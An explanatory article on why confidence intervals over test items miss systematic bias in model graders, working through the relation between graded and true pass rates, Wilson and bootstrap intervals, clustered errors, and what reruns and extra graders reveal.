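# Why confidence intervals over test items miss systematic error in model graders

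## Model graders, true labels and the two kinds of error

A model grader is a language model that marks the responses of another language model. Many sources call it an "LLM judge" or an "autograder". Researchers use model graders when a simple program cannot check the answers, as with medical advice or free-form explanations, because human graders are slow and expensive. These evaluations usually report a pass rate, the share of responses that the grader marked as passing, and careful reports include a confidence interval around it. The usual interval reflects how much the pass rate could vary with a different sample of questions. It does not account for a grader's tendency to accept wrong answers, because that tendency would persist with any other set of questions.

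### How a model-graded score comes about

An evaluation consists of n test items, each a question or task. The model under test writes a response to each item. The evaluator puts the item, the response and marking instructions into a prompt for the grader, which returns a mark. The score is the average of the n marks.

The marking instructions can be short. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions, supplies a short correct answer to each one. The grader (OpenAI's o3-mini) only has to decide whether the response matches that answer, allowing for equivalent forms such as a decimal in place of a fraction. Open-ended tasks need a rubric, a written description of what earns credit. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about which part of their aircraft wartime statisticians decided to reinforce. A response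 that names only the areas with the fewest bullet holes might earn 3 points out of 10. One that also explains that aircraft hit in those places often did not return would earn 9 or 10.

Medical benchmarks tend to split the rubric into small yes-or-no decisions. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 patient consultations from an existing benchmark to Japanese practice, with roughly 13 criteria for each. A criterion carries positive points if it describes desirable content and negative points if it describes an error. The grader decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the case's score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the maximum possible positive points. Each decision is binary, so it makes sense to start with the arithmetic of pass and fail even for scores that look more elaborate.

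All of these graders mark one response at a time. Pairwise grading instead shows the grader two responses to the same item and asks which is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes both designs and notes a trade-off between them: the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, while single marks may miss small differences between responses. Pairwise grading produces a win rate instead of a pass rate, and it adds another error, a preference for whichever response comes first or second. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and Claude-v1, another model of that period, in 24%. The discussion below is about pass rates unless it mentions pairs.

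### The reference label and the two pass rates

A grader can only be wrong relative to some other mark. The reference label is the mark treated as true for a response, and it usually comes from human experts. With it come two quantities that are easy to confuse:

- The true pass rate, θ, is the share of responses that would pass under the reference label.
- The graded pass rate, p, is the share of responses that the grader would pass.

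Both p and θ refer to the whole population of items from which the test is a sample. Fiedler (2026) states in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the observed fraction of passes on a test of n items estimates p, not θ.

Experts can disagree about the reference label. In the study by Hisada and colleagues, two physicians independently judged whether a response met each of 911 criteria, and they agreed on 75.6% of them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, assume that human disagreement is absent or is resolved by a protocol fixed beforehand. θ is then the pass rate under a particular labelling procedure, and a different panel of experts could give a different θ.

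Given a reference label, a grader can make two kinds of error. It can fail a correct response or pass an incorrect one. Four rates describe how often it does each:

- Sensitivity, q1, is the probability that the grader passes a response that is truly correct.
- Specificity, q0, is the probability that the grader fails a response that is truly incorrect.
- The false-acceptance rate, f, is the probability that the grader passes an incorrect response, so f = 1 − q0.
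- The false-rejection rate is the probability that the grader fails a correct response, 1 − q1.

Take a grader that accepts 90% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones: q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.7, f = 0.3. Lee and colleagues use the same values in their simulations. Suppose that it marks 1,000 responses, of which exactly half are truly correct. On average the marks fall out like this:

| | Truly correct (500) | Truly incorrect (500) | All (1,000) |
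|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 450 (q1 = 0.9) | 150 (f = 0.3) | 600 |
| Grader fails | 50 (1 − q1 = 0.1) | 350 (q0 = 0.7) | 400 |

The true pass rate is 50%, but the graded pass rate is 60%. The grader made 150 false acceptances and 50 false rejections, so it passed 100 more responses than were correct, which accounts for the ten-point difference.

### From the true pass rate to the graded pass rate

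The same bookkeeping works for any θ. A response can earn a pass in two ways. Either it is correct, which happens with probability θ, and the grader accepts it, with probability q1; or it is incorrect, with probability 1 − θ, and the grader accepts it anyway, with probability f. Adding the two gives

p = q1·θ + f·(1 − θ).

Collecting the terms in θ turns this into a straight line:

p = (q1 − f)·θ + f = J·θ + f.

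The slope J is Youden's J, a measure from diagnostic testing defined as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or q1 + q0 − 1. Since f = 1 − q0, this equals q1 − f. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader whose marks carry no information. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that J can fall to −1 for a grader that is reliably wrong, whose marks would become useful if reversed. In the running example, J = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the line is p = 0.6·θ + 0.3.

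On this line, the grader would pass 30% of responses if all of them were wrong and 90% if all of them were right, so each extra percentage point in the true pass rate adds only 0.6 of a point to the graded one. The last column below gives the share of responses on which the grader and the reference label agree.

| True pass rate θ | Graded pass rate p | Error, in points | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
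| 20% | 42% | +22 | 74% |
| 50% | 60% | +10 | 80% |
| 75% | 75% | 0 | 85% |
| 90% | 84% | −6 | 88% |

The same grader therefore overestimates the pass rates of weak models and underestimates those of strong ones. At a true pass rate of 75%, false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, so the measured pass rate is correct on average, though the grader is still wrong about 15% of the responses. Nobody can count on a model being at that point without already knowing θ.

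The agreement column shows that a grader can agree with the reference label on 80% of responses and still put the pass rate ten points too high, so high agreement, which is often cited in support of a grader, does not guarantee an accurate pass rate. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other, but their figure is for pairwise choices and is not directly comparable to those in the table. Agreement also changes with θ even when q1 and f are fixed. Collot and colleagues object to using plain accuracy to evaluate graders for this reason, since its value depends on how many of the labelled responses are correct.

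The identity p = J·θ + f holds however the grader works, because it only adds up cases. It applies to any population of responses, as long as q1 and f are the grader's average rates on that population. Applying rates from one population to another requires assumptions. The rates can also change a good deal with the grading prompt. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 endorsed an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. Fiedler estimated J for two graders marking two small models in two subjects and got values from 0.09 to 0.67. The running example is towards the favourable end of that range.

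Finding q1 and f for a given evaluation therefore requires a calibration set, a collection of responses that have both a grader mark and a reference label. The variation also matters for rankings. In a paired comparison, the same grader marks two models' answers to the same items, and the analyst compares the marks item by item. The grader has equal error rates if q1 and f are the same for both models; epidemiologists call such error "nondifferential". The rates can still differ when one grader marks both models, because one model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

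### What more items and more runs can remove

A score from a real test differs from θ for several reasons. To help separate them, we can ask what would happen if the evaluator added items or reran the grader on the same responses.

Sampling uncertainty is the variation in a score that comes from which items happened to be drawn. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. Another draw would have included some harder and some easier ones, and the score would have moved. More items reduce this variation. In the running example, with a true pass rate of 50%, the score on a test of 100 items typically lands about 5 points to either side of 60%; with 10,000 items it lands within about half a point. Marking the same 100 responses again does nothing for the choice of items. (The model under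 test may also answer differently if asked twice. Miller treats this as a separate component, which shrinks both with more items and with more responses per item.)

Grader noise is the variation in a grader's marks when it marks the same response repeatedly. Its size depends on the grader and the task. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that the marks of GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, agreed on 97.2% of rubric criteria across eight runs, while Hisada and colleagues put their re-grading noise at 7.3% of verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of responses of similar quality 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two responses between trials, so part of that figure may reflect a preference for position rather than chance. Noise averages out over both repeated runs and items,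 because each mark has its own random error.

Systematic grader error, or grader bias, is the error that remains after averaging over items and repeated runs. In the running example, it is the ten-point gap between 60% and 50%, which is the same size with 100 items as with 10,000. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a real case, a business benchmark on which the automated grader was on average 6.4 percentage points more lenient than the human graders.

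A grader can be consistent from run to run and still have a large bias. Lee and colleagues mention the extreme case of a grader that passes everything. Its marks are the same on every run and carry no information about the responses (q1 = 1, f = 1, J = 0). Less extreme graders can also differ from each other by more than either one varies between runs. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ten runs of the same grader on the same output gave faithfulness scores with a standard deviation of about 0.04. On the same measure, Mistral-Large-3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini gave 0.823, so at most one of them can match the reference label on average.

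The false-acceptance rate f alone does not show how much of the error is noise. One grader might pass each incorrect response in three runs out of ten, while another might pass the same three of every ten incorrect responses in every run. Both have f = 0.3, and both raise the average score by the same amount. Averaging the marks over many runs will not lower f for either grader. Taking a majority vote over runs creates a new grader with its own q1 and f, and would lower f for the first grader but not the second.

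*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) gives a version of this distinction for comparisons between AI systems. Its formula breaks the error variance of a score into terms, most of which are divided by the number of items. The term for a grader's leniency or severity towards a particular system is divided only by the number of graders, so with one grader, adding items does not reduce it. The formula covers differences between systems, so it leaves out any leniency that a grader shows to all of them alike. That shared leniency also adds error to a single model's pass rate.

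A confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a procedure with known coverage, which is how often, over repeated evaluations, the interval contains the quantity it is meant to contain. A 95% interval should do so 95 times in 100. Coverage is specific to one quantity, so an interval can have excellent coverage for one quantity and almost none for another. An interval built only from the grader's marks on n items is an interval for p. In the running example, if the model truly passes half its items, this interval will narrow around 60% as n grows.

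## What Wilson and bootstrap intervals measure and why grader bias stays outside them

The usual interval starts from the standard error, which is the typical distance between the score on one test and the average score over many such tests. Write p̂ for the observed score, the share of the n responses that the grader passed. Much of the later work on the subject starts from the recipe that Miller gives, which estimates the standard error as

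SE = √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

and takes p̂ ± 1.96·SE as the 95% interval. The recipe assumes that the items are independent draws from one population. It also relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent draws follows an approximately bell-shaped curve. For rubric scores that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the sample variance of the scores replaces p̂(1 − p̂). Miller notes that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the pass/fail formula for fractional scores too, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

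### The Wilson interval and small tests

The CLT formula is unreliable on small tests. If a model passes all 20 items of a test, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, even though 20 items are too few to establish a perfect pass rate. For scores close to 0% or 100%, the interval can also extend below 0% or above 100%.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids both problems. It contains every candidate pass rate π that is compatible with the observed score, in the sense that p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors of π. The standard error here comes from π instead of p̂:

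|p̂ − π| ≤ z·√( π(1 − π) / n ), with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval.

Squaring both sides and solving for π gives the two endpoints:

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z·√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

The 95% Wilson interval is 83.9% to 100% for 20 passes out of 20, 50.2% to 69.1% for 60 out of 100, and 56.9% to 63.0% for 600 out of 1,000. The formula assumes that items are independent and that each is marked pass or fail, so it does not apply to fractional rubric scores.

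Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods by simulation. They drew 100 pass rates at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 artificial tests from each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. Even at 100 items, the 95% CLT interval contained the underlying pass rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. The Wilson interval stayed close to its intended coverage, as did a simple Bayesian interval that treats all pass rates as equally likely before updating on the marks. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the CLT works well for benchmarks with thousands of items, but they argue against using it for the growing number of specialised benchmarks with tens or hundreds.

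These simulations draw each mark directly from the pass rate that the interval is supposed to contain, so the marks are correct by construction and p equals θ. The Wilson interval has better coverage of p in them than the CLT interval does.

### The item bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated sampling from the data. Applied to test items, it works as follows:

1. Collect the n marks that the grader gave.
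2. Draw n marks from this collection at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some items will appear several times in the new sample and others not at all.
3. Compute the average of the new sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions.
5. Sort the resulting averages and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

The bootstrap uses the sample in place of the population, so the variation between resamples imitates the variation between tests. This requires independent items, as before, and a sample large enough to resemble the population. It works with marks other than yes or no, and with statistics more complicated than an average. For a plain average, Miller considers the bootstrap common but unnecessary, because the CLT formula gives nearly the same answer with less computation. With 600 passes out of 1,000,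 the number of passes in a resample varies around 600 with a standard deviation of about 15.5, which gives an interval of roughly 57% to 63%, almost the same as Wilson's.

The bootstrap also has the same weakness as the CLT formula on small tests. If all 20 marks are passes, every resample is 20 passes and the interval again has zero width. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals fell short of their nominal coverage in much the same way as CLT intervals.

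### Items that come in groups

Many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage or one question in several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong, so ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten questions about ten passages. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. It adds to the ordinary squared standard error a term for every pair of items in the same group, which is positive when their scores tend to be high or low together:

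SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²)·Σ (sᵢ − p̂)(sⱼ − p̂),

where sᵢ is the score on item i and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items that share a group. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was about three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which consists of school mathematics problems in several languages, it was 1.9 times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, the difference was only 10%.

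The correction needs a fair number of groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of school mathematics problems from templates. A program checked the answers, so no model grader was involved. Each sample contained 100 problems, either one from each of 100 templates or ten from each of ten templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten. The ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. With ten templates, a bootstrap that resampled whole templates instead of single problems raised coverage to 85%, still below the intended 95%.

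The cluster bootstrap does worse with fewer groups. Qiu also drew sets of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs from 12 code repositories. When the 40 tasks came from two repositories, the cluster bootstrap interval contained the full benchmark score 53% of the time. With only one repository, the interval never contained it, because there was no second repository to compare with the first.

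Information from outside the test restored most of the lost coverage. Qiu used a separate pilot set of 15 original questions to estimate the correlation between variants of the same template at 0.74. For groups of ten, a standard formula from survey sampling converts this correlation into a widening factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8. After being widened by this factor, or by its equivalents for the other designs, the ordinary intervals covered the score between 93% and 98% of the time.

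### Every resample repeats the grader's mistakes

All of these methods take the grader's marks as input, sometimes along with how the items are grouped. In the running example, the model truly passes half of its items, but a typical test of 1,000 items yields a list of 600 passes and 400 fails. About 150 of those passes are false acceptances and about 50 of the fails are false rejections, but the list doesn't show which ones.

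If step 2 of the bootstrap picks an item whose incorrect response the grader accepted, that item enters the resample as a pass. On average, each resample therefore contains 150 false acceptances and 50 false rejections, like the original list, and its score is ten points above the share of correct responses. The resampled scores spread around 60% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and fewer than one in a billion would be as low as 50%. To resample the grader's error, one would need a new grader for each repetition, or at least some correct marks to compare with the old ones.

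The Wilson interval uses the same input as the bootstrap but doesn't resample it. It contains the values of π that could plausibly produce the observed share of passes. Because the grader assigns those passes, the interval estimates p.

Choosing the interval more carefully cannot avoid this. If a perfect grader marks a model that truly passes 60% of items, each mark has a 0.6 probability of being a pass. The same is true when the grader in the running example marks a model that truly passes 50%. If items are independent, the marks have the same distribution in both cases, so any method that uses only the marks produces intervals with the same distribution too. A narrow interval centred on 60% would contain the first model's true pass rate but not the second's. If q1 and f are unknown, a graded pass rate of 60% is compatible with every true pass rate from 0% (if f = 0.6) to 100% (if q1 = 0.6).

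Qiu's 40 tasks all came from a single repository, so comparing them with each other could not reveal whether that repository was easier or harder than the others. Similarly, when one grader marks every response, its average leniency affects all the marks, and comparing them cannot reveal it. Clustered standard errors can capture grader error that differs between groups, for example if the grader misreads all ten variants of one template but none of another. The clustered interval still omits error that is the same in every group.

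### Random mistakes already count towards the width

One might expect an unreliable grader to produce a wider interval, as an unreliable thermometer produces scattered readings. The grader's mistakes do contribute to the width. The variance of a single mark is p(1 − p), and it splits into three parts:

p(1 − p) = J²·θ(1 − θ) + θ·q1(1 − q1) + (1 − θ)·f(1 − f).

The first part comes from the mix of correct and incorrect responses among the items. The second comes from the grader passing some correct responses and failing others, and the third from it doing the same with incorrect responses. In the running example, with θ = 0.5, the parts are 0.09, 0.045 and 0.105, for a total variance of 0.24. The second and third parts, which come from grading mistakes, make up more than 60% of it.

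The standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) already includes random grading mistakes that are independent from item to item, so adding another term for them would count them twice. It does not include the grader's bias, which is the distance from p to θ, because variance measures only the spread of the marks around p.

The interval's width is also a poor indicator of a bad grader. A perfect grader's marks for the same model would have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, slightly more than the 0.24 above, so the flawed grader gives a little narrower interval. A grader that passes everything yields a Wilson interval of 99.6% to 100% on 1,000 items, however good or bad the model is. Rerunning the grader on the same responses would not expose these errors either. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports graders that were highly consistent across repeated runs but severely biased towards the response in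 a particular position.

### Coverage in the running example

By definition, the Wilson interval for 100 items contains the true pass rate of 50% whenever the observed score is within 9.8 points of it, which means between 41 and 59 passes. The grader passes each response with probability 0.6, so the number of passes averages 60 and is 59 or lower in about 46% of tests. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true pass rate slightly less than half the time.

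With 1,000 items, the interval contains 50% only if the score is within 3.1 points of 50%. The grader passes 600 responses on average, so it would have to pass no more than 530, which happens in fewer than one test in 100,000. The table shows how this changes with the number of items, and its second column gives the interval for a test on which exactly 60% of responses passed.

| Items n | Wilson interval at a score of 60% | Tests whose interval contains p = 60% | Tests whose interval contains θ = 50% |
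|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.2–72.4% | 94% | 66% |
| 100 | 50.2–69.1% | 95% | 46% |
| 400 | 55.1–64.7% | 95% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 56.9–63.0% | 95% | practically none |

The interval contains p as often as it should at every test size, but it contains the true pass rate, θ, less often as the test gets larger. Intervals from small tests contain θ more often only because they are wide enough to reach it.

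When a grader is biased, adding test items can make the interval less likely to contain the true pass rate, contrary to the usual advice about improving an evaluation. An evaluator who finds an interval of 50% to 69% too wide and adds 900 items will get a more precise estimate of the grader's pass rate, but the new interval will almost certainly exclude the true one. The extra items are still useful if the evaluator also corrects for the grader's errors, because a corrected interval has to account for both sampling uncertainty and uncertainty about those errors.

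### The size of the bias and the point where it vanishes

Subtracting θ from p = J·θ + f gives a formula for the bias:

bias = p − θ = f − (1 − J)·θ.

In the running example, this is 0.3 − 0.4·θ. The bias is zero where

θ = f / (1 − J) = f / ( f + (1 − q1) ),

which is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 in the example. At this crossing point, the share of false acceptances among all responses, f·(1 − θ), equals the share of false rejections, (1 − q1)·θ. A grader that is much more prone to accept wrong answers than to reject right ones has a crossing point close to 100%, and it overestimates nearly every model. A strict grader has a low crossing point and underestimates most of them.

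At the crossing point, the uncorrected interval happens to cover θ as often as it covers p, but a small change in θ is enough to make the two coverage rates differ. The table gives the Wilson interval's coverage for different models, each scored by the same grader on 1,000 items.

| True pass rate θ | Graded pass rate p | Bias, in points | Tests whose interval contains θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | +6 | 2.5% |
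| 65% | 69% | +4 | 24% |
| 70% | 72% | +2 | 72% |
| 75% | 75% | 0 | 95% |
| 80% | 78% | −2 | 64% |
| 85% | 81% | −4 | 8% |

A bias of two points already does visible damage at this sample size, since the interval extends less than three points to either side. As a rule of thumb, coverage of θ drops to about a half when the bias is as large as the half-width of the interval, which happens at roughly

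n = z²·p(1 − p) / bias².

For a graded pass rate of 60%, a ten-point bias equals the half-width of the 95% confidence interval at 92 items, while a one-point bias equals it at about 9,200. Whether a small bias can be ignored therefore depends on the number of test items. A grader that is good enough for a benchmark of 200 questions may be inadequate for one of 20,000, even if its error rates are the same.

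### Simulations of uncorrected scores

Three groups of statisticians have measured the coverage of uncorrected intervals on simulated data, for which they knew the truth. Lee and colleagues used the same grader as the running example. They varied the true pass rate from 0% to 100% in steps of five points and generated 10,000 tests of 1,000 items at each rate. The coverage of the interval around the raw score was near zero at all but a few rates. This is expected from the second table above, because only a few of the rates they tested are close enough to 75%. They also note that existing methods for computing error bars, including Miller's, treat the grader's marks as true labels.

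Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, covered a wider range of graders. They set sensitivity and specificity to 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 in all combinations, varied the true pass rate from 10% to 90%, and generated 1,000 datasets of 2,000 items for each setting. The raw score's nominal 90% intervals again showed severe undercoverage, except when the true pass rate was near 50% and sensitivity equaled specificity. This exception follows from the formula for the crossing point. If q1 = q0, then f = 1 − q1 and the crossing point is 50%, regardless of how accurate the grader is. Even the best grader in the simulation, with both rates at 0.8, would turn a true pass rate of 30% into a graded one of 38%, a bias of about seven standard errors.

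Both simulations assume that the grader's marks depend only on whether the response is correct, with fixed error rates. They confirm the arithmetic of the bias but cannot show how real graders behave. Chen and colleagues tested real graders using votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the responses of two anonymous models. They took between 414 and 494 votes for each of three pairs of models and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same responses. The aim was to estimate Claude Opus 4's win rate among the human voters. In the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2's uncorrected 90% interval contained the human win rate in almost all of 1,000 random splits of the data, while GPT-4o-mini's never did. In the comparison with Qwen3-235B, both graders' intervals had 0% coverage.

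These results are all-or-nothing partly because each split used 90% of the same votes. The 1,000 intervals for a given grader were therefore nearly identical, so either almost all of them contained the human win rate or almost none did. The figures are weak evidence of how often an interval would succeed on fresh data. But they show that a recent grader's bias can exceed the width of the interval, and that the same grader can look excellent in one comparison and fail completely in another.

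*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in leaderboards. Many leaderboards rank language models from pairwise verdicts with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which gives each language model a score and assumes that the probability of one beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. When several graders supply the verdicts, the standard version assumes they are all equally able to tell good responses from bad ones. Xu and colleagues simulated graders of unequal ability. Their version multiplies the score difference by a factor specific to each grader, so a weak grader's verdicts are close to random even when one model is much better.

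The simulations used 500 datasets for each setting, with 10 to 100 models and 5 to 20 graders, and computed 95% intervals for the scores. The standard statistical model's intervals contained the true scores less than 95% of the time, and coverage fell further as the number of comparisons increased. That model ignores differences between graders, which biases the estimated scores by an amount that does not vanish with more data, while the intervals keep shrinking around the biased values. A model that estimated each grader's ability kept its coverage close to 95%, as expected, because the simulated data came from that same model. The bias here comes from differences in how sharply graders discriminate, not from leniency, and the analysis uses no human labels. But any bias that stays constant while the intervals narrow, including one caused by leniency, reduces coverage in the same way.

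### How lenient real graders are

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher false-acceptance rates than the 30% in the running example. Language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, and human experts labelled almost 6,000 pieces of feedback from six of these models as valid or invalid. Fourteen models then made the same judgement. Most of them recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically also accepted more than 75% of the invalid feedback, so their specificity was below 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity, 53.5%, and the lowest sensitivity, 83.8%.

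Jain and colleagues present this as confirming, in newer models, a tendency that Thakur and colleagues observed in 2024. The newest graders in their own study date from the first half of 2025, so the exact rates may not describe current models. The study also covers only one task, which is hard because the grader has to understand the student's program, its error and the proposed repair. Jain and colleagues leave it to future work to find out whether other tasks give similar results.

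A grader that accepts most wrong answers can still have only a small bias on strong models. A grader with q1 = 0.96 and f = 0.75, round numbers at the edge of the reported ranges, has a J of 0.21 and a crossing point at a true pass rate of 95%. Experts judged between 86.5% and 95.4% of the feedback valid, depending on the model that wrote it, so these graders were close to the point where their errors cancel. On a model with a true pass rate of 93%, the example grader would be only 1.5 points too generous. If it kept the same error rates on a model with a true pass rate of 50%, the measured pass rate would be 85.5%, and with 1,000 items the Wilson interval would run from 83.2% to 87.5%. The error rates might well be lower for the weaker model, whose mistakes could be easier to spot.

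High agreement with the experts would not reveal this, because even a grader that accepted everything would have agreed with them on more than 92% of the feedback. The graders generally overestimated the models' pass rates, but the largest single error was an underestimate. One grader put the pass rate of Qwen Coder Plus at 75.2%, while the experts put it at 92.8%. A strict grader errs this way when the true pass rate is above its crossing point, because there are many correct responses to reject wrongly and few incorrect ones to accept wrongly.

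Newer graders also have substantial error rates on some tasks. Comparing Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3-235B, Chen and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.2 agreed with the voters in 64% of cases where they preferred Claude and in 50% of cases where they preferred Qwen. If a preference for Claude counts as a pass, that is a sensitivity of 0.64, a specificity of 0.50 and a J of only 0.14. These rates would turn Claude's human win rate of 45.1% into about 56%, reversing the order of the two models. The estimates come from only about 50 votes, and a single user's vote is a noisy reference label, so some of the disagreement may come from inconsistent voting. The 6.4-point leniency in the 2026 business benchmark is smaller, but it equals the half-width of the interval at around 225 items if the graded pass rate is 60%.

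### When the grader's own score is the target

The Wilson interval has its nominal coverage if the evaluator states that the target is p, the share of responses that this grader, with this prompt, would pass. The first table above shows coverage of 94% to 95% for p at every size. Some evaluators may have good reasons to want p. For instance, a team that uses a grader to filter training data needs to know how many responses will get through the filter, including the ones that should not.

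In some evaluations, p is an adequate substitute for θ. When the grader only has to compare a short final answer with a known solution, both of its error rates may be small enough that the bias is small relative to the width of the interval. The evaluator has to check this with reference labels, because the error rates can't be estimated from the grader's marks alone.

For most evaluations, however, the restricted target doesn't support the claim that people want to make. The sentence "the model answers 60% of medical questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 57% to 63%" is about correct answers. If a hospital requires a rate of at least 55%, the whole interval is above the requirement, but the model's true rate in the running example is below it. The evaluator can make the interval valid again by replacing "answers correctly" with "receives a pass from the grader", but the hospital would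 then lack the information it needs to apply its rule.

The restricted target also changes whenever the grader changes. Suppose a second evaluator marks the same 1,000 responses with a stricter model that accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. If half of the responses are correct, the stricter model will pass about 45% of them, giving a Wilson interval from 41.9% to 48.1%. The first grader's interval runs from 56.9% to 63.0%. Each is a valid 95% interval for the share that its own grader would pass, but the two do not overlap, and the true pass rate of 50% lies between them.

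## What repeated grading and additional graders can reveal

An evaluator without human labels can still test a grader by running it again on the same responses, rewording its prompt, or having other models grade the responses too. Each test varies something that a confidence interval over test items holds fixed, so the change in score gives an idea of how much that factor matters. These tests don't reveal errors that stay the same across all the runs, prompts and graders.

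### Items, runs and graders in one formula

Suppose that k graders each mark the same n responses r times, and the evaluator reports the average of all the marks. Suppose also that the graders are random draws from a larger population of possible graders. The expected squared distance between the score and the true pass rate θ is then

σ²(items)/n + σ²(graders)/k + σ²(items × graders)/(n·k) + σ²(runs)/(n·k·r) + b².

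- σ²(items) is the variation between items in the mark that a typical grader gives.
- σ²(graders) is the variation between graders in their overall pass rates.
- σ²(items × graders) covers the quirks of one grader on particular items, such as a question that it alone misreads.
- σ²(runs) is grader noise.
- b is the average bias of the whole population of graders.

This adapts Anand's formula for differences between AI systems to a single model's pass rate. This kind of decomposition comes from educational testing. The formula includes b² because the target is θ, not the average grader's score.

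More items reduce every term with n in its denominator, while more runs reduce only the run term. Only more graders (a larger k) reduce the grader term, and none of these changes reduces b². If graders' pass rates differ with a standard deviation of 4 points, three graders leave an uncertainty of 4/√3, or about 2.3 points, however many items are graded. The table combines this uncertainty with the item-level variance of 0.24 from the running example. It omits b and any reduction in the item-level terms from extra graders.

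| Items n | Standard error, 1 grader | 3 graders | 10 graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 points | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

With one grader and 1,000 items, the true standard error is almost three times the usual estimate of 1.5 points, even if graders are unbiased on average.

Anand measured this trade-off using 350,000 marks from nine graders, each of which scored dozens of AI systems three times on four sets of items. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, one grader needed 153 items to distinguish the systems as reliably as two graders did with 30. On the other three sets, two graders with 30 items were more reliable than one grader with any number of items.

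### Running the same grader again

Repeated runs help most when the grader's mistakes are random. Suppose the grader in the running example decides independently on each run, passing every correct response with probability 0.9 and every incorrect one with probability 0.3. On 1,000 items, averaging ten runs would reduce the standard error from 1.5 points to 1.0, but the score would still centre on 60%, which is ten points too high.

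Real graders seem to repeat most of their mistakes. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) split a grader's error on each answer into a systematic part, its average over runs, and a fluctuation around that average. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash marked 998 answers to factual questions twice with each of four grading methods, and human annotators checked 400 of the answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the marks from the two runs differed by 0.014 to 0.021 on average, while the error against the human labels, with correct and incorrect answers weighted equally, was 0.077 to 0.116.

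The method that used right-or-wrong marks marked about 20% of the correct answers wrong and about 3% of the incorrect ones right. If those mistakes had been independent between runs, the two runs would have disagreed on about 32% of the correct answers and 5% of the incorrect ones, but they disagreed on only 1.8% of all answers.

Feng and colleagues trace much of this to such graders' lists of accepted answers, which are often incomplete. In their development data, the dataset's list-based labels marked 26 answers wrong that annotators judged factually correct. These answers received average marks of 0.29 to 0.34 from graders that had only the list, and 0.65 to 0.78 from graders that also had retrieved facts. Neither rerunning a grader nor adding a second one with the same list can reveal a missing entry.

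Yagubyan found that repeating the grading beyond about 20 runs added little reliability. In *MÖVE*, ten runs of GPT-4o Mini on 200 outputs per task gave 95% intervals between 0.009 and 0.021 wide for the average scores. These widths are about the size of the gap between neighbouring models in the ranking, so grader noise is not always negligible.

Evaluators who measure noise this way should check that each repeat call produces a new response. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeat calls at first returned identical copies of earlier responses, which had been stored by the service that relayed requests to the graders. The graders looked perfectly consistent until the response identifiers revealed the copies.

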